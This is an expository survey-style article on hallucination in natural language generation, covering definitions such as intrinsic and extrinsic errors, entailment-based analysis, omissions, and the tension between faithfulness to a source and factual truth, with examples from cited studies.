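# Hallucination across Text Generation Tasks: Summarisation, Data-to-Text, Dialogue and Question Answering

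## What is hallucination in generated text, and why study it across tasks?

Natural language generation is the automatic production of text from a document, data, a conversation or a question. Systems that do this often hallucinate in fluent prose. A hallucination is generated content that its source (the material the output should be based on) does not support or, where there is no source, content that is factually false. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invented news article in which a company called TechCorp reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, and its chief executive blames supply chain disruptions. The machine's summary gives the correct revenue but says that TechCorp exceeded expectations and that the chief executive praised its strong performance. Because the revenue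 figure is right and the sentences read well, a reader who has not seen the article has little reason to doubt the rest.

That example comes from summarisation, which condenses a document into a shorter text with its main points. Most hallucination in summarisation occurs in abstractive systems, which compose their own sentences. A system that only copies sentences from the document has less opportunity to invent content. Data-to-text generation describes structured records, such as the box of facts beside a Wikipedia biography, in a sentence or paragraph. In dialogue, the system writes the next reply based on the conversation so far, sometimes with a passage of background knowledge or a description of the character it should play. Question answering takes a question, with or without documents to consult, and returns an answer. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks who won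 the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model names Haruki Murakami instead of the actual winner, Jon Fosse.

Adding plausible content that the input does not contain can be an error in one task and acceptable in another, because these tasks differ in how much of the output should come from the input. A good summary needs nothing beyond the document, and a good description of a table needs little beyond the table. A reply in casual conversation may include an opinion or a fact from elsewhere, which often makes it more engaging. A question asked without a source text provides nothing to check the answer against.

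### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A decoding rule picks a token, the program appends it, and the computation starts again with the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end. For an input *x* and an output made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

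P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

Every token the program has already written is part of the input for the next one, so an early error stays in the text and later words can build on it. The formula gives the probability of a continuation without checking any claim against the source document or the world, and a probable continuation is often but not always true. The output also depends on the decoding rule. A greedy rule always takes the most probable token, while a sampling rule draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same request can produce different answers on different runs. When sampling, a temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more or less frequent.

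For years developers built a separate system for each task. They collected sources paired with reference texts (human-written summaries, descriptions or answers) and adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make each reference text more probable given its source. Developers train a large language model in stages, and only some stages use such pairs.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text that nobody has marked as true or false. Its weights come to encode grammar, style and a great deal of factual information. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from these weights without a document or a search. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the pretrained network is general-purpose, so developers can adapt it to a wide range of applications.

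After pretraining alone, a language model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of requests and good responses, after which it tends to answer. Training on human preferences usually comes next. People compare several responses to the same request and choose the better ones, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then use reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error guided by a score, to shift the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. People may prefer an answer for its accuracy, but also for its tone or completeness, and they can reward accuracy only where they can check it.

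Prompting happens after all this and does not change the weights. The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies, which contains instructions and sometimes a few worked examples or a document. The model acts as a summariser when the prompt contains an article and a request for its main points, and as a data-to-text system when it contains a table. The same weights can now be used for all four tasks, but what counts as a correct output still depends on the task.

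### How the word came into use

The term "hallucination" was used in computer vision before it was applied to generated text, and there it described something useful. Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, wanted to sharpen the tiny faces that surveillance cameras record. Their algorithm learned from photographs which fine detail usually goes with which coarse pattern in a face, and used this to add detail while enlarging an image four to eight times in each direction. They wrote that the extra pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated". From three slightly shifted images of 12 × 16 pixels, the algorithm produced a face with recognisable eyebrows and lips, although the input held hardly any evidence of them. On miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, it did worse than ordinary interpolation, presumably because it was adding facial detail. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a short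 history of the term, finds the same favourable sense in work on repairing damaged parts of pictures and on synthesising new ones.

Filling in typical details became an error once researchers asked systems to describe a picture instead of improving it. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a system called Neural Baby Talk, which described a woman in one photograph as talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, although the photograph shows no bench. For 80 kinds of everyday object, the researchers checked each caption against what human annotators had outlined or mentioned in the image. Depending on the system, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on the standard test set named at least one object that was not there.

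To find out where the extra objects came from, they also trained a small language model that received only the preceding words of a caption, not the image. The captioning systems that hallucinated more tended to make the mistakes this model would make, such as placing a fork beside a plate of broccoli. The usual automatic scores did not reliably penalise these mistakes. For example, CIDEr, which rewards similarity to human-written captions, gave the caption with the bench 0.87 and another system's correct caption, without the bench, 0.54. Several systems trained directly to raise their CIDEr score hallucinated more often than the versions without that training.

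In the same year, *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied the word to translations "completely untethered from the source material". A simple search found inputs that triggered such translations, and many common variants of the translation systems were susceptible, though adding altered examples to the training data made the failures significantly rarer. As Liu and colleagues recount, the term then spread to table-to-text generation and summarisation, and in summarisation it came to cover much smaller departures from the source, including any part of a summary that the document does not support, even if that part is true. As models became more capable, the term widened again to include false statements about the world, whether or not there was a source text. Some recent work extends it to agents, which are models that act over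 many steps in a software environment, when an action does not fit the instructions or what the environment shows.

Critics object that the word "hallucination" implies perception. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) takes up this objection from an article by Smith and colleagues, and *AI Hallucinations* relays a complaint from the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that the word is a misnomer. The best-known alternative is "confabulation", the clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication", but they keep "hallucination" as the general term.

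### From a survey by task to surveys by stage

By the early 2020s each task had its own literature on the problem, with its own measures, remedies and, to a surprising degree, vocabulary. Researchers who asked human judges whether a text agreed with its source called this quality faithfulness, factual consistency, fidelity or factuality, and some used "factuality" even when they checked the text only against its source. Ji and colleagues first posted their survey in February 2022, and they wrote it because nobody had reviewed this work as a whole. A review of summarisation alone can rank the methods tried on summaries, but it cannot show whether hallucination has the same cause in dialogue or whether a measure built for one task would work for another. Ji and colleagues ultimately wanted general measures and a shared benchmark.

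The survey begins with the factors in data, training and decoding that contribute to hallucination across the tasks, and with ways to measure and reduce it. It then covers abstractive summarisation, dialogue, generative question answering, data-to-text generation, machine translation and vision-language generation (such as image captioning). An update in January 2024 added a part on large language models.

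Studying hallucination across tasks shows where the same method is useful for more than one of them. One way to check a text is to generate questions from it, answer them from the source and see whether the answers agree. Researchers have used versions of this method for summaries, dialogue and descriptions of data. Comparing tasks also shows where views differ on unsupported content. Ji and colleagues accept some of it in chit-chat as long as it is factual, but report that summarisation researchers do not agree on whether a true addition to a summary is desirable.

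Several problems remained unsolved. Most measures gave one combined score for intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Work on remedies had focused on the intrinsic kind, and no method of cleaning training data worked for every task. Ji and colleagues also offered no theory of how hallucination varies with the size of a model or its data, or of how low the rate could go.

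Ji and colleagues broadened their definition of hallucination as their survey grew. Liu and colleagues quote the definition as "generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which suits a summary or a description of a table. In the part on large language models, Ji and colleagues also count departures from world knowledge. That part groups research by type of measure and type of remedy instead of by task, a reorganisation that later surveys completed.

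Zhang et al. (2025), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, sort hallucinations by whether the output conflicts with the user's input, the model's earlier text, or established facts. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, instead organise the field by stage, separating data, training and inference (when the finished model generates text). For each stage, they ask what causes hallucination and how developers can detect, mitigate or prevent it. This scheme is probably more useful to someone building a model, because it links a remedy to the stage where a developer could apply it.

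Its evidence base is narrow, though. Lamba and colleagues started with 157 articles and kept 30, and they excluded 58 of the others because the full text was unavailable. They also compare their survey with ten earlier ones on thirteen aspects and credit their own with covering all thirteen. They credit Ji and colleagues' survey with six, not including detection, which is hard to reconcile with the space it gives to measures for finding unsupported text.

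Yang and colleagues move further away from organising the subject by task. They treat hallucination as one of nine concerns about foundation models, including privacy, security and bias, and examine it across models that produce text, images and video. Biswas, Dutta and Werth still compare five tasks in *Hallucinations in LLMs and Resolving Them*. They expect the comparison to reveal general trends and help form a unified idea of the problem.

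There is a good argument for the newer arrangements when one model does all four jobs, because a gap in its pretraining data can show up in any of them, and four separate accounts of that gap would be repetitive. But someone has to identify an error before tracing it to a stage, and researchers working on different tasks can disagree about whether the same words are an error. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher in open-domain question answering might not, because it is true. If a developer announces a technique that cuts hallucinations by 40%, the figure depends on which rule the developer used to count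 them, and the improvement may not carry over to a task that uses the other rule.

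## How is hallucination defined when there is an input to check against?

When a system generates text from a source, a reader can check the output against that source without having to establish what is true in the world. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts.

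Their example for summarisation is a short passage about vaccines. According to the passage, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the initial outbreak, and a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year, although clinical trials have already started. A summary that gives 2021 as the year of the first Ebola approval contains an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the passage. If another summary includes the claim that China has already started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, that claim is an extrinsic hallucination, because the passage doesn't identify who is running the trials and so neither confirms the claim nor rules it out.

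Neither label depends on what the regulator or China actually did. If the passage gave the wrong date, a summary with the correct one would still be an intrinsic hallucination. The claim about China may well be true, but it would still be an extrinsic hallucination. Under the survey's rule, a single unsupported span of words makes the whole summary count as hallucinated.

### What counts as the source, and how much may be added

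Applying these definitions requires deciding what the source is. The source differs between tasks, as these examples from the survey show.

| Task | Source | Output that contradicts it | Output it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | The document | The first Ebola vaccine won approval in 2021 (the document has 2019) | China has started COVID-19 vaccine trials |
| Data-to-text | A table or other records | A basketball team's record is 18–4 (the table has 18 wins and 5 losses) | The team has won six of its last seven games |
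| Dialogue | The conversation so far, plus any background knowledge supplied | A hotel is in a high price range (the input has "moderate") | The hotel is in San Diego |
| Question answering | World knowledge, or the web pages consulted | The Dow Jones is an index of 30 stock indexes (the page has 30 companies) | A Sadducee is a person who acts deceitfully |

Ji and colleagues report very low tolerance for unsupported content in summaries and in descriptions of data, such as tables of patient information or experimental results.

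Tolerance for hallucination is higher in dialogue than in summarisation, especially in open conversation, although the definition is the same. The survey's reason is that a dialogue system should give users the information they need, or an engaging reply, without repeating what the speakers have already said. In one of the survey's examples, two people are discussing tennis and one asks who the other likes best. The reply "I like Roger Nadal the most!" is an intrinsic hallucination, because it combines the names of two players in the background passage, Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal. A reply that picks Novak Djokovic and adds that he has played among the world's top ten is an extrinsic hallucination, because the passage does not give his ranking, though few people chatting about tennis would object to it.

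Question answering had no standard definition of hallucination when the survey appeared. Ji and colleagues write that researchers in this area mostly take world knowledge as the source, yet in their two examples they check the answers against Wikipedia pages. The choice of source can change how an answer is classified. They class the answer about Sadducees as extrinsic because they could not verify it from the pages. It would be intrinsic if checked against world knowledge, since the Sadducees were a Jewish group of the Second Temple period. Liu and colleagues argue that nobody should call an output a hallucination before specifying the reference world, the inputs visible to the model and the rule for which of them prevails in a conflict.

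Researchers often leave the definition of hallucination unspecified. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination in generated text from 2019 to 2024. Agreement with the input was by far the most common standard in every task, though question answering had the widest mix of standards. Only seven papers used external knowledge, and for 11 the reviewers could not tell what the annotators had checked against. The papers were generally vague about whether a hallucination had to contradict the source or merely go beyond it, and five gave no definition.

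### Entailment

The everyday words "support" and "contradict" are based on a relation called entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, a 2026 paper on machine reasoning, defines this using possible worlds. A text T entails a sentence *h*, written T ⊨ *h*, if *h* is true in every possible world where all the sentences of T are true. The symbol ⊭ means "does not entail" and ¬ means "not". Words keep the same meanings across these worlds, so "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" because no world contains a thin, overweight Tom. This inference is not valid in formal logic alone, which does not include the meaning of "thin".

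For any pair of texts there are three possible verdicts, which Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, illustrates with a woman who is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog. It follows that she is on the phone (entailment). She cannot be asleep (contradiction). She may or may not be walking her dog (neutral). The two kinds of hallucination correspond to the last two verdicts:

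- intrinsic: source ⊨ ¬output
- extrinsic: source ⊭ output and source ⊭ ¬output

A sentence can be true without following from the text. In another of Poliak's examples, the premise is that Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany. The claim that Becker is a Wimbledon champion is true, but it does not follow from this premise.

Language researchers often use a looser notion of entailment than the possible-worlds definition. Poliak quotes the guidelines for an early entailment dataset, which told annotators to accept inferences that are very probable but not completely certain. In that dataset, "60,643 interviews with adults" is labelled as entailing that "more than 60,000 adults" were interviewed. Strictly, it does not, because if 700 of the adults had been interviewed twice, there would be fewer than 60,000 adults. Hardly anyone would call the second statement a hallucination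 if it appeared in a summary, but that judgement depends on how probable the inference must be, and people set different thresholds.

### Checking in both directions

Both definitions of hallucination concern what the output adds or gets wrong. Entailment can also define omissions if we test whether the input follows from the output. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, use both directions for systems that put a list of facts into words. They say a text contains a hallucination if it does not follow from the facts, and an omission if one of the facts does not follow from the text.

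Dušek and Kasner give the example of a place called Blue Spice, which the data describe as a pub in the riverside area. The system writes, "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." This sentence gives the location but doesn't imply that Blue Spice is a pub, so there is an omission. The data don't mention children, so there is also a hallucination. Dušek and Kasner used an automatic entailment checker to test both whether the text entails the data and whether the data entail the text. *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, another data-to-text paper from 2020, uses the term semantic fidelity for the same standard, which a text meets if it accurately conveys all the input data and adds nothing.

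### Four ways for output and input to come apart

In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), Kees van Deemter notes that these schemes disagree about simple cases and combines them into one analysis, with a restaurant, *x*, as the running example. The input has three parts: *x* is a restaurant, its food is Italian and its price is low. The output "*x* is an affordable Italian restaurant" is well matched, because input and output each follow from the other. They can fail to match in four ways.

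The output may be too weak. "*x* is an Italian restaurant" is true whenever the input is true, but it is also true when *x* is an expensive Italian restaurant and the input is false. So the output follows from the input, but the input does not follow from the output, because the output omits the price.

An output may be too strong, as in "*x* is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant". This implies everything in the input, but the input leaves open whether the restaurant is vegetarian, so the output does not follow from it.

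If neither the input nor the output follows from the other, van Deemter asks whether both can be true. The input and "*x* is a veggie restaurant" can both be true, since some cheap Italian restaurants are vegetarian. They are logically independent, and the output adds that the restaurant is vegetarian but omits its cuisine and price. "*x* is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" contradicts the input because the two cannot both be true, assuming that a restaurant has only one cuisine.

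Contradiction needs its own category only when neither the input nor the output entails the other. If a consistent input entails the output, it cannot also entail the output's negation. If a consistent output entails the input, the input cannot contradict it.

| Output | Input ⊨ output? | Output ⊨ input? | Relation | Intrinsic/extrinsic scheme | Two-way check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| affordable Italian restaurant | yes | yes | well matched | no error | no error |
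| Italian restaurant | yes | no | too weak | no category | omission |
| affordable veggie Italian restaurant | no | yes | too strong | extrinsic | hallucination |
| veggie restaurant | no | no | independent | extrinsic | hallucination and omission |
| affordable Norwegian restaurant | no | no | contradictory | intrinsic | hallucination and omission |

The last two columns show what each scheme merges. Under Ji and colleagues' definitions, an output that is too strong and one that is independent of the input are both extrinsic hallucinations, though the first keeps everything in the data and the second loses most of it. Dušek and Kasner's scheme separates these two but gives the independent and contradictory outputs the same pair of labels. A diner might read "veggie restaurant", which the data cannot confirm, or "Norwegian", which the data contradict. Van Deemter points out that such errors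 carry different risks, so an evaluation that adds them together hides a difference its users would want to know about.

The analysis also applies to numbers. Suppose the input gives the temperature as above 22 degrees. Then "above 21" is too weak, "above 23" is too strong, "below 25" is independent and "below 22" is a contradiction. Van Deemter also examines a third scheme, by Craig Thomson and Ehud Reiter, which sorts errors by the kind of word at fault. On van Deemter's reading, all four of these would simply be incorrect numbers under that scheme.

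Van Deemter has separate subcategories for sentences that are always true and sentences that are never true, since generated texts do sometimes contradict themselves. "*x* is Italian or not" is true in every world, so it follows from any input and counts as too weak. "*x* is a veggie steak restaurant" is true in no world. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including the input, so this sentence counts as too strong.

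### Why omission belongs here

Van Deemter's standard for a text is a version of the courtroom oath, which demands the whole truth. Ji and colleagues' definitions do not cover omissions, so they cannot distinguish a complete description from one that is true but too weak. If a weather forecast does not mention a hurricane, listeners will infer that none is coming, and the forecast will have misinformed them if one arrives, even if every sentence in it was true. Van Deemter also borrows an example of a half-truth, in which a man boasts of a permanent job at a company without mentioning that the company is nearly bankrupt. Some annotation schemes cover such omissions. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), the labels for errors in descriptions of data include "Misleading", for a fact that is technically true but leaves out important information or distorts the context.

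The strongest evidence that omissions do harm is from medicine. Reiter (2026), in *Dont ignore omissions!*, cites a study by Wu and colleagues of language models' recommendations for 100 real medical cases. In 23% of the cases the models gave responses that could cause serious harm, and 76% of these were omissions. Researchers nevertheless focus more on hallucination. Reiter searched the 2025 papers of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and found 96 that mentioned "hallucination" and none that mentioned "omission". A word search will miss papers that discuss the problem as coverage or completeness, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

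Omission and hallucination are different errors, so it helps to use separate terms for them. Schmidtová and colleagues found one medical evaluation whose definition of hallucination included missing information. Its hallucination rate would not be comparable with one from a study that counted only additions.

### Hard cases

Entailment depends on what a sentence means, which is not always its literal meaning. Van Deemter's example is a forecast of "wall-to-wall sunshine" for a sunny day. The data do not mention walls, so a literal check would classify the phrase as independent of the input, even though it is a good match. The same problem can arise on the source side. Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, describe a chat in which Alyssa jokes that the best part of the singer Fergie's national anthem is that she acts like she nailed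 it. The model summarised this as Alyssa liking the anthem. A literal check might pass the summary, though it gets her opinion backwards. Van Deemter's answer is that "follows from" has to take account of context, irony and implication as well as literal meaning. This is right, but it relies heavily on the judgement of whoever is checking.

Vague words are harder to check, because even a careful reader may be unable to say whether, for example, "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 degrees. Dušek and Kasner met this problem in restaurant data, where their checker rejected "cheap" as a rendering of "less than £20". It also rejected "adult-only" for a restaurant marked as not family-friendly, which is reasonable, since a restaurant can be unsuitable for families without turning children away. Even van Deemter's well-matched sentence depends on reading "affordable" as equivalent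 to a low price.

Some additions are probably true given the source. Van Deemter found these in a pilot study of commercial advertisements and left open whether they are hallucinations. Ramprasad and colleagues found many when GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca, summarised everyday conversations. In one conversation, Greg asks Betsy to pick up Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which is the obvious guess but is never stated. Such inferences made up about 38% of the two models' errors, compared with 1% for BART, an older model trained specifically to summarise. Under the strict definition of entailment they are all extrinsic hallucinations, while under the looser one some are not errors. Ramprasad and colleagues think the stakes should count, since guessing that two speakers are related is less serious than inferring from talk of blood sugar that a patient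 has diabetes.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, tried to make part of this grey area precise. They set up a separate class for summary sentences that follow from the source document only when it is combined with outside knowledge. For example, a news report mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. This follows only if one knows that the winner gets a green jacket. Of 2,044 summary sentences, about 9% fell into this class, and about 15% either contradicted the document or were supported by neither the document nor outside knowledge. Of GPT-5's sentences, 6% were clearly unfaithful, and another 16% depended on outside knowledge or had more than one reading. Its rate of unfaithful sentences would therefore be 6% or 22%, depending on whether one counts the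 disputed sentences.

Another approach is to permit small inferences and forbid specific additions. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark covering several tasks, accepts a "modest inference" but treats an added purpose or causal explanation as an unsupported detail. This is close to how people read, but it does not settle whether "their son" counts as a modest inference.

Careful annotators disagree about such cases too. For *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition in detecting hallucinations, five people judged whether a reference text entailed each output. They were split on 29–32% of the items. The organisers reviewed 200 of the judgements and could reconstruct sensible reasoning behind every one, so carelessness probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

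The logic also has limits that more careful reading would not fix. It shows whether information is missing, but not how much or how important it is. "*x* is a Norwegian restaurant" gets the same label as "*x* is an affordable Norwegian restaurant", although the first also omits the price. The labels don't depend on topic either, so given the restaurant data, "The cat is on the mat" is logically independent of the input, just as "*x* is a veggie restaurant" is. Van Deemter accepts these limits as long as people know about them.

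### When the whole analysis applies

Summaries raise a different problem, because they are meant to leave things out. A faithful summary follows from its document but does not entail it, so in van Deemter's terms every good summary is too weak. The requirement that input ⊨ output still applies. The reverse requirement has to become something like "the important parts of the input follow from the output", and logic alone cannot determine which parts are important.

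When a system doesn't have to express every fact in its input, checking for omissions requires a separate standard for what the text should include. Dušek and Kasner limit their two-way check to systems that must express every fact, and suggest that where a system first selects some facts, the check could be run on the selection. This works if the selection is explicit, which it rarely is when a model summarises an article. The alternatives Reiter describes are to compare the text with an agreed list of required content or to ask domain experts whether it includes the key points. For example, a summary of a medical consultation has to include a patient's remark about feeling hot all the time, and recognising why requires medical knowledge.

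Van Deemter concludes that the analysis applies in full if and only if the system's task is to express all the information in its input. Some data-to-text systems have that task, and so do translation systems, since a translation should be equivalent to its original. The analysis applies partly to summarisation and image captioning, where only the test for unsupported content stays the same.

Conversational replies are less closely tied to their input, which helps to explain the tolerance that Ji and colleagues describe. For example, neither the reply "I like Djokovic" nor the question that prompted it follows from the other. This logical independence is normal in conversation but would be a serious error in a description of a table.

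Open questions fit worst, because a question is not a body of information for the answer to express. One could count everything the model learnt in training as its input, but van Deemter points out that such an input would tend to contradict itself. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so no answer would be unsupported unless one used a non-classical logic. An evaluator can still check whether an answer contradicts itself or is empty. In place of the two entailment tests, which ask whether the answer follows from the input and whether it covers the input, van Deemter asks whether the answer is true and whether it is informative enough. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which van Deemter co-wrote, also argues that definitions need rethinking for question answering, because its answers often rest on world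 knowledge rather than a well-specified input.

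## How is hallucination tied to factual truth?

Checking an output against its source does not show whether the output is true, because the source may be wrong and information the output adds may be correct. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with verifiable facts about the world. Ji and colleagues point out that the two are the same if one treats the source document as the "facts". Otherwise, a statement can be faithful or not and factual or not, which gives four combinations.

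| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | A summary reports that Edinburgh Zoo's panda may soon give birth, as the article does | A description dates the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, as the data do (the battle took place in 1620) |
| **The source does not support it** | A summary calls "Mr Juncker" the President of the European Commission, a title the article never mentions | A summary places a siege in Sydney at the "Waverley cafe", a name that is neither in the article nor correct |

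Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations do not correspond to the two columns, since either kind can be true.

### True additions in summaries

Unsupported additions to a summary are true more often than one might expect. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) extracted 2,838 entities (names, places, dates and numbers) from 800 summaries that the model BART had written of BBC news articles. Two of the researchers and three graduate students checked whether each entity followed from the article and, if it didn't, looked it up, often on Wikipedia or Google.

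About 68% of the entities followed from the article. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were neither supported nor true. The remaining 1.9% misused something in the article. For example, one summary put a collapsed power station in Swansea, which was the home town of a man who died at the station. Of the hallucinated entities outside this last group, 51% were true. The real share may be higher, because the annotators labelled an entity non-factual when they could find nothing online to prove or disprove it. Their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

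These figures come from one model, BART, and one dataset, XSum, which pairs each article with a one-sentence summary by a BBC journalist. In roughly three-quarters of the training pairs, the journalist's sentence contains an entity that does not appear in the article. BART therefore saw many such additions in training, and a model trained on other summaries might make fewer.

Cao and colleagues also wanted to separate true additions from false ones without looking anything up. For an entity *e*, the rest of the summary *c* and the source *S*, they computed two probabilities:

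- prior: P(*e* | *c*), from a model that sees only the rest of the summary
- posterior: P(*e* | *c*, *S*), from a model that also sees the article

They reasoned that the article should do little to raise the probability of a wrong entity. The posterior averaged 0.76 for supported entities, 0.60 for true additions and 0.13 for false ones. To classify a new entity, they found the 20 annotated entities with the most similar values and took the majority label. They also used a third value, whether the entity appeared in the article.

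This method correctly classified 91% of entities as factual or non-factual. A simpler rule, which treats everything missing from the article as false, was right for 81%. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because most entities were true and labelling them all true would have been right about 85% of the time. In a separate test with three categories (supported, true addition and false addition), the method identified only 56% of the false additions.

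The method probably measures what is familiar from training. When Cao and colleagues trained the second model on CNN and Daily Mail articles instead of BBC ones, many of the true additions got a low posterior. This suggests BART had learnt those facts from the BBC articles in its training data. If so, the method should be reliable only where the training articles are accurate and cover similar events.

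In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez and colleagues accept true additions if they improve the summary. Cao and colleagues agree, and when they used their classifier to train a summariser, they penalised only the entities it classed as false. The share of entities classed as factual rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and true additions became slightly more common. They measured these changes with the same classifier, so the gain may be partly circular.

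### Faithful answers from a false source

The opposite case is an answer that is faithful to an incorrect source. If the model learnt the correct fact in training, the source conflicts with its parametric knowledge, and the model can either repeat the error or depart from the source.

Older experiments differ widely on how often models follow the passage they are given. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, in which models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time, with one by Xie and colleagues, in which models followed the passage about 96% of the time. Longpre and colleagues swapped a single name in an existing passage, so the other details still pointed to the original. Xie and colleagues used newly written passages that were consistent throughout. This difference may explain much of the gap, although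 the two studies also tested different models.

Jeripity Venkata tested models on 450 factual questions, on topics ranging from obscure to famous, and put one confident, false sentence before each question. For example, the model read that David Nutter directed the film *Supercock* and then had to name its director, who was really Gus Trikonis. The prompt did not tell the model to trust the sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

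Models followed the false sentence less often when the conversation began with their own answer from memory and the user then said that a new source disagreed. In this version, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. How well known the fact was also mattered. In the same version, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 84.6% of the most obscure facts but 53.8% of the most famous. Instructions had the largest effect. When the prompt asked the models to use their own knowledge, the rate ranged from 6% to 71% across the five models tested.

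In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) doing data-to-text generation are less faithful to the data when it is false. They took facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and made false versions by swapping in other real names, places or dates. Nine open-weight models then described both versions in four languages. An LLM scored each text for faithfulness from 1 to 5, and texts based on false data scored only 0.05 points lower on average.

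Even that small penalty may not be real. Kochelka and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators and found it more generous to descriptions of true data, by about four times the size of the penalty. A different judge, which agreed less well with the annotators, put the penalty at 0.18. The models may also have missed many of the errors, since the best of them correctly classified data as true, false or invented only 54% of the time. But the large models were almost as faithful to data they had classified as false as to data they had classified as true, so failure to spot the errors is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

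There were exceptions, including the Battle of White Mountain example, where Llama 4 Scout restored the true date of 1620 despite an instruction to preserve every value exactly. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because Kryl had not yet been born. Many readers would prefer both corrections to the errors in the data, but they are hallucinations by the standard of faithfulness.

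Testing whether a model follows a false source is not enough to show that it relies on its source in general. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) describes a case in which Llama 3.3 70B correctly took the answer "Catalan" from an altered passage that conflicted with its knowledge. After the researchers deleted the key evidence, the model answered "Spanish" from memory, when it should have said that the passage did not contain the answer.

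How much faithfulness is desirable depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks for a summary of a mistaken article needs to know what the article says, but someone who asks a medical question may be harmed by an answer that repeats a source's mistakes. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) replaced the treatment in medical questions, and in the evidence supplied with them, with a counterfactual one. Given this evidence, the models answered much as they had for the original treatment, and the paper cautions that closer adherence to the evidence is not necessarily better.

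### Definitions for models that answer without a source

All these experiments had a source text to compare the output with. A chatbot answering from memory has none, so the source-based definitions cannot be applied directly. For question answering, Ji and colleagues treat world knowledge as the source. But if the source consists of all the facts about the world, faithfulness and factuality are the same thing, and the old terms no longer express the distinction they were meant to. The extrinsic category also becomes nearly empty, because the facts either support or contradict almost any definite claim.

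Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) replaced the old division with two new main types, factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. They argue that people use large language models for open-ended requests, where most hallucinations are factual errors, and that these models are also supposed to follow the user's instructions.

A factuality hallucination may contradict known facts, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. It may also be a fabrication that nobody can verify, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger". A faithfulness hallucination may depart from a supplied text, such as a summary that puts the source of the Nile in a mountain range instead of the Great Lakes region. The output may also contradict itself, as when a model correctly reaches 2*x* = 8 but then concludes that *x* = 3, or it may fail to follow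 instructions. In the survey's example of the latter, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris.

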